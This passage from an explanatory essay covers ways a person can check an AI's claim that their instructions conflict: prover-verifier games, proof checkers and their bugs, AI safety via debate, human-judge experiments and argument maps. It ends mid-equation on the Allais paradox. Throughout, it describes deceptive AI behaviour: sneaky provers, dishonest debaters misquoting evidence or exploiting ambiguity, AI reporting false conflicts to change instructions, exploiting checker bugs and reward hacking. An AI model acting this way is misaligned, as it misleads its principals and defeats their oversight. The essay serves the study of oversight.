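The researchers trained a small model, the *verifier*, to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the *prover*, wrote the solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

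They also asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge. As the game went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the training had used only a small model as the judge. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. The same process can therefore make correct prose easier to check and false prose more convincing. The helpful prover also improved less at solving the problems than a model trained only for right answers.

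Those problems were simple, and the models are now old, but highly capable models still don't always write clearly. In an October 2026 Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a blogger who found most of OpenAI's new mathematics papers hard to read, even for experts. According to the blogger, someone asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the papers and got it.

This suggests a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model can look for the proof without having to write clearly, a checker can test it, and another model can rewrite it for people. The rewritten version may contain an argument that the checker did not test, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes paper. The rewriting model should therefore link each sentence to a step in the checked proof, so that a reader or a second program can compare the two.

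### Is trusting a checker just another kind of deference?

A director who believes a conflict exists because a checker approved the proof has not examined the grounds for it. They have deferred to a program instead of an AI, and probably understand neither. Mathematicians often have to defer too. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify every result.

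Checkers also make mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers is false. The proof was wrong, but Lean's checker accepted it because of a bug. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it because the version used had a different bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a sceptical blog post, responded that its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one had missed.

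Such cases appeared two days later. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, reported in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that an OpenAI model specialised in security had helped find further mistakes in Lean's checker, and that nanoda caught all of them. He also noted that the developers had released a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. A second checker is therefore useful, but only if its users keep it up to date.

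Trusting a checker is still deference, but it is much safer than trusting the AI that reports the conflict. The AI may gain from the principal's decision, and it can choose its words to suit the listener. The checker's rules are fixed before the AI makes its claim. They are the same whether the proof counts against the schools quota or the quota for the North, and persuasive wording does not affect the result. Since the program is public, a trustee who wants to keep the schools quota can run the same proof through another checker and look for a mistake.

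The objection is stronger if an AI searches for bugs. Applying the same rules to every proof doesn't help if the AI has found a false proof that the checker accepts. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls this worry theoretical, and Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted. But AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and after a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, Breitner built a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in that proof is consistent. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

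This doesn't remove the need for trust. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency under Breitner's supervision, and that Lean's official checker tested that proof. The official checker is the program that had the bugs, so this is somewhat circular. Con-leche also depends on the software that turns its code into a running program. Lean therefore also includes a version in a different programming language, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

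None of this helps if the AI runs the checker itself, because the principal would again be taking its word for the result. Someone else has to run it, which can be difficult when a proof is very large. Xena Project's author ran out of memory while trying to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic. The director could check a proof about the foundation's budget on a laptop.

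## Debate between two AI systems before a human judge

A proof checker can confirm that the foundation's four recorded wishes conflict, but it can't show whether the director meant the ban on double counting to apply to the budget. To find out, somebody has to search old emails and interpret them. In one proposal, a second AI system looks for mistakes in the first one's report, and a person decides which system is right.

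Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* describes a simple version, in which one expert makes a recommendation, another argues against it, and the user rewards whichever is more persuasive. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, developed the idea into a game for two AI systems, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
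4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Irving and colleagues intended the game mainly for training. If honest answers win, an AI system trained to win will learn to give them, and it can later answer without a debate. A principal who doubts a reported conflict could also use a debate to examine the report. Both uses depend on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may be true for only some questions.

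In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only that point, without comparing beaches or weather. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of defending Alaska, she would have lost, because she would have admitted that Bob had refuted her answer.

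A debate therefore follows only one sequence of arguments out of a huge number of possible ones. That sequence is good evidence only if each debater made the best available reply at every step. For example, Alaska would have won if Bob hadn't known about expedited passports.

### What a judge with little time can decide

Complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve, makes this idea precise. It replaces the judge with a program H that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Irving and colleagues compare three arrangements:

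| Arrangement | Questions the judge can decide | Name of the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge works alone | Those it can answer quickly | P |
| One AI system supplies a witness | Those whose "yes" answers it can check quickly | NP |
| Two AI systems debate with optimal play | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

In a debate about a question q, Alice can force a win exactly when

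∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can make a first statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can answer with x₂, and so on, until the judge H decides in her favour. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also state how many are below 500 and how many are above. Her two figures have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. For the primes below a trillion, this takes about 40 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

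The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant in which one AI writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one step that it thinks is wrong. For a computation of a million simple steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits (zeros or ones). Twenty give the step's location, and three give its two inputs and its output.

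Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to be able to count the primes himself to know which half of Alice's count is wrong.

### A debate about one email

The director can check a short derivation and a proof checker can test a long one, so neither needs a debate. An opposing AI system is more useful for testing the attribution and the consistency requirement.

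Suppose a trustee judges the following debate and can open any email in the foundation's archive.

1. Alice claims that the director's four wishes conflict, and gives the sum.
2. Bob accepts the sum and the three quotas. But he claims that the ban on double counting was only for the audit, so a grant to a school in the North can count toward two quotas in the budget.
3. Alice replies that the ban had no such limit. She quotes the director's instruction to "list each grant under one quota only".
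4. Bob replies that Alice left out the start of the sentence, and he names the email.
5. The trustee opens the email and reads, "For the auditors, list each grant under one quota only." Bob wins.

The debate quickly narrowed to a single sentence for the trustee to read, because Bob accepted everything except the scope of one rule. He can't go back to disputing the quotas later.

The trustee has to get the email from the archive because a debater could misquote it. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the debaters can't falsify the evidence they reveal. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

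The verdict also depends on how well Alice searched. If a later email had extended the audit rule to the budget, she should have cited it in her next reply. Her silence is evidence that no such email exists only if she could have found one and wanted to win.

A debater can also exploit vague words. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. Bob could ask a saved copy of Alice whether "schools" includes nurseries, and the copy wouldn't know which answer would help Alice because it doesn't know which point the debate has turned to.

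Disputes about the consistency requirement may be harder to settle. Bob might argue that the quotas were only targets and that the director expected to miss some of them. If no emails or meeting minutes settle this, the debate has to end with a question to the director.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics and other questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both debaters know is wrong but in which neither can find the error.

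A simple illustration uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors may take far too long. Alice, a dishonest debater, claims that it has no factors below a certain value and none above it. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he guesses a range and Alice splits it in two, he has to guess again.

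Bob can tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, 99.9% of the steps will pass a check, compared with 100% in a correct argument. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the error, and debate was supposed to make that much checking unnecessary.

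Building such an argument takes little skill. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way, and so on. Each claim sounds like something an honest debater would say. If the answer is wrong, the debater will probably end up with several false claims to build on.

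Honest arguments can be long too. An expert often knows something from experience and would need many steps to justify it to a layperson. An AI that has read ten years of the director's emails might correctly recognise what the director means by "support", but have no short argument for that interpretation.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*:

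1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

Alice gains if she predicts the direction of Bob's error correctly, and she gains more if the error is large. In the last round, his error is the difference between his estimate and the judge's decision. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between his estimate and what his next set of estimates implies.

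Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones. One of them is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice challenges is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Bob can therefore defeat the argument without finding the mistake.

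The guarantee has two parts:

- **Completeness:** An honest Alice can expect at least a certain minimum reward, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all the smaller questions and her argument is stable.
- **Soundness:** Against any dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low, and it takes him not much more computation than she uses.

An argument is *stable*, with parameter ρ, if small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

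If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. The soundness guarantee is an average over many questions, so an individual verdict can be wrong. Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so Alice can make only a few at a time. In an early version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the researchers have since corrected.

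### Why a minimal conflicting set is a fragile argument

A newer protocol gives a guarantee for each question rather than on average across questions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer to each. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and they debate that part in the same way.

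If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a part that she also answered wrongly. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and repeating the debate raises that probability. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question the human judge and can't look inside the judge's reasoning.

A minimal conflicting set is the most sensitive kind of argument, because it shows a conflict only if the AI has read every wish in it correctly. ρ therefore equals the number of wishes in the set. If the AI has misread any of the foundation's four wishes, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a misread one at random. For a cycle of fifty preferences, his chance may be only one in fifty.

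Adding wishes can make the argument more robust. The director in the earlier example promises at least 10% of the budget to each of twenty programmes and bans double counting. A minimal conflicting set has eleven promises and the ban, so ρ is 12. But if Alice's argument uses all twenty promises, she can be wrong about nine of them and the rest will still conflict. Her conclusion fails only if she misread the ban or at least ten promises. If Bob picks the ban with probability 1/3 and each promise with probability 1/30, he has at least a one in three chance of picking a misread wish when her conclusion fails, so ρ drops to 3.

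An AI could therefore show the director a minimal set, which is easiest to check, and say how many promises it could have misread with the conflict still remaining. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate only the less precise ones. This division suits a conflict claim well.

### Experiments with human judges

All these theorems assume that the judge can answer the final, simple question. They don't establish whether debate helps real people, and early results on that were mixed.

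Irving and colleagues began with an AI judge that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Its accuracy was only 74.4% if the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance.

Experiments in 2022 found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported more success when the debaters could read and quote a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between AI models also helped in this setting. Most wrong verdicts in those debates occurred because the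 debater with the correct answer performed poorly, mainly by choosing bad quotations. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

Two later experiments tested people who already had beliefs about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

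Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among five procedures. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
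| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Rahman and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate among mainstream judges. These judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved with both methods, with no significant difference between the two.

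In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debate group improved significantly, to 57.6% correct, but that is still not much better than guessing. The group also happened to start well below 50%, so some of its gain may be due to chance. When other participants read a debate and then answered a question about a related topic, 58.4% were right, which isn't significantly better than chance.

Combining the votes of several judges worked better. These group decisions were correct 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. The foundation could therefore ask three trustees to read the same debate and vote separately.

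Replacing the trustees with AI judges would be riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop wasn't quite statistically significant. Three smaller open models all became less accurate.

### Debate or a single adviser?

When an AI reports a conflict today, the principal usually hears from that AI alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is the single-adviser arrangement from the debate experiments. The judge cannot tell an honest adviser with no contrary evidence to show from a dishonest one who is hiding it. If Alice alone had quoted the director's email, the trustee would have had no reason to look for the missing words.

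The experiments may exaggerate the average benefit of a second debater, because their single advisers were wrong about half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would have done as well with one who was right about 70% of the time as they did with debate. Many current AI systems are more reliable than that on factual questions.

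Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic adviser. They told 192 people that an AI model was right most of the time, and gave each person four questions about law, medicine and an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The difference was not significant, and both groups would have done better by always accepting the model's answer, which was right 75% of the time. The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but they also made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. This was a much weaker test than a full debate, since the two sides never replied to each other.

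Another experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compared debate with an adviser that didn't have to argue for false answers. Debate still helped, but the judges were AI models.

For conflict claims, though, people's accuracy when the adviser is wrong matters more than their average accuracy, because the main worry is an AI that reports a false conflict to get an instruction changed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who began with the right answer and met an adviser arguing against it kept their answer only 49% of the time. A second debater is most valuable in that situation, provided it tries to win. If Bob is a copy of Alice and also wants less money to go to schools, he may not mention the missing words.

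People might also learn from experience how far to trust an adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that they can, but only if they learn the true answers afterwards. But the director would rarely find out whether a reported conflict was real.

### When the judge's own wishes are in dispute

So far, a trustee has judged the debate about the email. The director could judge it instead, and knows those wishes better than anyone else, but it is the director's consistency that is in question. No experiment on AI debate seems to have asked people to judge a debate about their own wishes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions without correct answers, but its judges were AI models. Psychologists have shown people arguments for and against their own choices, but did not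 have AI systems argue the two sides.

The director's verdict can mean two things. "The ban was only for the audit" may be a claim about what the email meant when the director wrote it, or a decision about what the rule should be from now on. The director can misremember what the email meant, but has the authority to decide the rule. The AI should therefore ask both what the instruction covered at the time and whether it should apply to this year's budget. A trustee with access to the archive can help answer the first question.

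Debaters could also win by changing what the director wants. Arguing about masks doesn't change how well they filter the air, but Bob might persuade the director that 30% for core costs was always too generous. The conflict would disappear and Bob would win without finding a mistake in Alice's report or saying anything false. Alice could win just as unfairly by persuading the director to adopt a stricter ban. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI judges, warns that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. It adds that results may differ on tasks involving value judgments.

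The list of wishes the director confirmed beforehand offers some protection. The debaters could argue only about whether those wishes conflict and whether the AI recorded them correctly. If the director changed a wish during the debate, the change would go on the list as a new wish but wouldn't count in either debater's favour.

The director also has a personal stake in the result, because agreeing with Alice means admitting to having given impossible instructions, while Bob's answer is reassuring. Irving and colleagues worry that people may judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a single adviser defended a judge's mistaken belief, the judge corrected it only 19% of the time. Alice might help by pointing out the mistake, but people find it harder to accept that they have contradicted themselves than that they were wrong about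 masks. Some directors may have the opposite bias and assume that the AI must have noticed something they missed.

More judges would reduce random errors, but they wouldn't remove a bias that all the judges share. Three trustees can outvote the director on what an email says, but they have no authority over what the director wants. Courts don't let people judge cases in which they have a stake. The foundation can follow that rule for questions about its archive, but only the director can say whether the schools quota still matters.

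## Argument maps

In a debate, the debaters choose which premises the judge hears. An *argument map* is a diagram that shows all the stated premises at once, so readers can decide which to doubt. It puts claims in boxes and uses lines to show which claims support or oppose others. The logician Richard Whately described a way to diagram arguments in the 1820s, but the method became popular only after software made maps easy to draw and rearrange.

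Davies, Barnett and van Gelder describe the conventions of argument maps in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*. The main claim, or *contention*, goes at the top, with the reasons for it underneath. Premises that support a claim only together are *co-premises* and share one shaded area, while independent reasons get separate areas. For example, if the contention is that we should go to Rome on holiday, the city's beauty is one reason. "We could visit your relatives" and "we really need to visit them" are co-premises of another. An objection can attach to the contention or to any single premise. Ideally, each line of reasoning ends in a source that readers accept without further argument.

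### The foundation's conflict as a map

Each box must contain a claim that could be true or false, so an instruction such as "at least 40% of the budget goes to the North" has to become "the director requires at least 40% for the North". The map then shows whose requirement it is, and the director can deny having set it.

Here is the map in words, with an objection that the director might make to each premise:

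- No budget can meet all four of the director's instructions, *because* (both premises needed):
  - The instructions require at least 105% of the budget, *because* (all four premises needed):
    - The director requires at least 40% for the North. *However:* 40% was a hope, not a minimum.
    - The director requires at least 35% for schools. *However:* this quota also covers nurseries.
    - The director requires at least 30% for core costs. *However:* the director has since dropped this quota.
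    - The director forbids counting a grant toward two quotas. *However:* that was only for the audit.
  - No budget can cover 105%. *However:* the foundation can draw on its reserves.

The argument needs all of its premises, so refuting any one of them defeats it. The objection about nurseries corrects a premise without refuting it, since the quota still takes 35% of the budget whichever grants count toward it. So the director has to check whether each objection is true and whether it would remove the conflict.

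If the director adds the thirteenth instruction, the quota for the other regions, it conflicts with the quota for the North, so the map gains a second, independent reason. Showing that the ban on double counting was only for the audit would then defeat the first reason but not the second. Someone who won the argument about the ban over email might easily think the whole problem was solved.

### What a map can hide

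The sentence "your quotas add up to 105%" doesn't mention the ban on double counting or the spending limit. A good map gives each its own box. Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding such unstated premises:

- **The Rabbit Rule:** every term in the conclusion must appear in a premise, so that nothing comes out of thin air like a rabbit out of a hat.
- **The Holding Hands Rule:** any other term in a premise must also appear in another premise.

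Suppose an AI argues, "The instructions require 105% of the budget, so no budget can meet them." Because "105%" appears only in the premise and "no budget can" appears only in the conclusion, the argument needs an unstated premise that contains both, such as "No budget can cover 105%."

These rules would not reveal that the AI had dropped the words "for the auditors" from the director's email. The map looks complete because the misrecorded ban contains every term the argument needs. The director can catch this error only by comparing the box with the email, so the map should link to the email.

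A map also doesn't prove that its conclusion follows. Davies and colleagues point out that the software doesn't check validity, so each line is only the mapmaker's claim that one thing supports another. If the schools quota were 25%, the total would be 95% and there would be no conflict, but an AI could still draw the same boxes and lines. The AI therefore needs to support the map with a sum or a checked proof.

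### Computing which arguments survive

Computer scientists have a more formal way to represent disputes. In an *argumentation framework*, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow from one argument to another. A program ignores what the arguments say and works out from the arrows which of them survive. Consider four arguments about the foundation:

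- A: The four instructions conflict because they need 105% of the budget.
- B: The ban on double counting was only for the audit, so they don't conflict.
- C: A later email extends the ban to the budget.
- D: That email is a draft that the director never sent.

D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. The most cautious method works as follows:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
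3. Accept any argument whose attackers are all on the rejected list.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

Nothing attacks D, so D is accepted and C is rejected. C was B's only attacker, so B is accepted and A is rejected. The accepted arguments, {B, D}, form the *grounded extension*, and there is no conflict. Without D, the grounded extension would be {A, C}, and there would be a conflict.

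Suppose D is instead a second email, sent on the same day as the first, saying that the ban does not cover the budget. C and D attack each other, so every argument has an attacker and the cautious method accepts none. Dung also defined a less cautious method. A set of arguments is *admissible* if its members don't attack one another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. The largest admissible sets, called *preferred extensions*, are {A, C} and {B, D}. Both are defensible positions, and the director can choose between them by deciding which email applies.

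The calculation is reliable, but it takes the arguments and arrows as given. If an AI invented the draft email, the program would still use it to defeat C.

Some systems also give each argument a strength between 0 and 1, which can misrepresent a conflict. Suppose an AI enters the four instructions as separate supporting arguments, each with strength 0.9. The DF-QuAD formula gives them a combined strength of 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999. If the director refutes one, its strength drops to 0, but the combined strength drops only to 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, even though the conflict has disappeared. The AI should enter the four instructions as a single argument, since none of them supports the conclusion alone.

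### Months of practice with maps

Most research on argument maps concerns students who learn to draw them. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder (2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. Scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 in the 15 studies of courses that used mapping most intensively. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. Researchers often call a gain of 0.8 standard deviations large.

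For comparison, van Gelder cites a gain of about 0.11 from an ordinary semester at university and an effect of 0.34 from critical-thinking courses in general. These figures come from other collections of studies, with different students and tests. Van Gelder helped develop the method. He noted that nobody had yet run a large randomised trial.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports a study with its own comparison group. Over several years, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers and spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, they answered 2.6 more questions correctly after the seminar than before. A comparison group of 56 students improved by 0.5 questions. The difference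 between the groups' gains was 0.71 standard deviations. In a smaller comparison, a grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also gave higher marks to the essays of those who had.

Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random, but they recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted to take the seminar. A bigger problem is that seminar students also worked in small groups and received detailed individual feedback, while the comparison group had no training in analysing arguments. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from the maps.

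Feedback from a computer may be less effective. Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009), in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*, measured a gain of 0.45 standard deviations over a semester. In a 2006 blog post, *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, van Gelder complained that other researchers usually failed to reproduce the good results because they left out a crucial ingredient of the method, such as a lot of practice or practice of good quality. If he is right, a map without such practice probably won't do much.

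The wider evidence is inconclusive. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies in higher education, found that 34 were quasi-experiments, which compare groups without fully random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. A 2026 meta-analysis of 14 studies found significant gains in critical thinking and writing, according to FDU, the university where one of its authors works. The gains were largest when students used the tools for focused instruction rather than throughout a course.

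### Readers who are handed a map

The foundation's director will read the AI's report without first taking a 12-week seminar, so studies in which people receive a finished map are more relevant. Their results are less encouraging.

In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 students ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, either as a map or as text. The students given maps remembered more of the argument but didn't understand it better.

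In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (2013), the researchers found the same pattern with 131 students. To test comprehension, they asked the students whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main claim. Argument maps are designed to show this, but map readers averaged 6.6 correct answers and text readers 7.2, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would average 6. In another experiment, with 286 students and a different topic, map readers again remembered more at first, but their advantage was no longer significant a week later.

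These students knew a test was coming and had to answer from memory, so they may have concentrated on memorising. But a principal can keep the map in view while checking it against the original emails. So the studies show that seeing a map doesn't automatically make an argument clear, but they don't show that maps are useless for checking.

### Maps written by language models

Language models can now draw a map for almost any argument. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 produce 180 maps explaining answers to puzzles, 120 arguing for the correct answer and 60 for a wrong one. The only structural fault was too many connecting lines, which occurred in five maps. Among the maps for correct answers, 13% included unnecessary steps and 8% contained claims about pictures that readers couldn't reliably verify.

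The maps for wrong answers contained errors that a careful reader could find. Half of these maps drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out an essential condition. The maps for correct answers had almost none of these errors.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether 204 people would notice such errors. Each person answered 15 questions. After each answer, they read an explanation and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations argued for wrong answers. Some people saw maps, and others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points.

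On hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, people with maps were 20 percentage points less likely to follow wrong explanations and 18 points more likely to replace the wrong answer with the right one. Maps made no difference on easy verbal puzzles.

On puzzles about visual patterns, people did worse with maps. Their rate of correcting wrong explanations was 23 points lower, and their rate of rejecting correct ones was 19 points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a map can show the steps of a verbal argument, but checking a visual pattern requires looking closely at the picture. People with maps also spent less time on these puzzles, 28 seconds instead of 37.

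Participants preferred the format that helped them less. They found maps less satisfying than text for verbal puzzles and more satisfying for visual ones. An AI company that chose the format its users liked best would choose the less helpful one for both kinds of puzzle. The benefit of maps on verbal puzzles seemed to go mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

The foundation's conflict is more like a verbal puzzle than a visual one. But the puzzles included all the information needed to solve them, so a reader could notice that a map had left out a condition. The director can notice such an omission only with access to the original emails. Wang and colleagues also note that their puzzles lacked the ambiguity and trade-offs between values that real decisions often involve.

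*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that draws a map with each answer and lets users edit it. In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review a paper, and the map gives acceptance a strength of 40%. The researcher raises the confidence in the box about having enough time from 0.60 to 0.90, and the strength of acceptance rises to 52%. The language model then accepts the change, drops a related objection and draws a new map, which gives acceptance a strength of 63%.

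This is a good way to explore what follows from one's own beliefs. But a director could also remove an unwelcome conflict by lowering the confidence of one box. If the purpose is to check the AI's claim about past instructions, the director should support any change with evidence, such as the email about the audit.

Nowak and colleagues compared maps with ordinary step-by-step reasoning for two models on three benchmarks and found no consistent loss of accuracy. Scores with maps ranged from about five points lower to three points higher. These results don't show that the maps themselves are accurate, because a model can give a correct answer with a faulty explanation. A map also shows only the reasoning that the model writes out, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer. The researchers plan to study whether the maps help people find deliberately inserted errors.

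So far, the main evidence that maps aid verification comes from Wang and colleagues' results on hard verbal puzzles. There are more teaching studies, but they mostly show that people reason better after months of guided practice. A map is probably worth offering when a conflict takes several steps to derive, provided each box links to its source. For the foundation's four instructions, a numbered list with the same links would probably work just as well, and the director wouldn't have to learn how to read a map.

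## What people do when shown inconsistencies in their own choices

At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais tested the American statistician Leonard Savage during a lunch break. Savage had come to present a theory of rational choice built on a few basic rules, or axioms. Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. Savage reversed one of the answers and later said that in doing so he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

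Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the version that Allais published, with prizes in millions of French francs:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

Savage took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Allais thought a prudent and perfectly rational person might do the same.

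The two answers conflict under *expected utility theory*, which Savage was defending. In this theory, each prize x has some value u(x) to the person, who multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the higher total. Preferring the safer option in the first choice means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring the riskier option in the second choice means that

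0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

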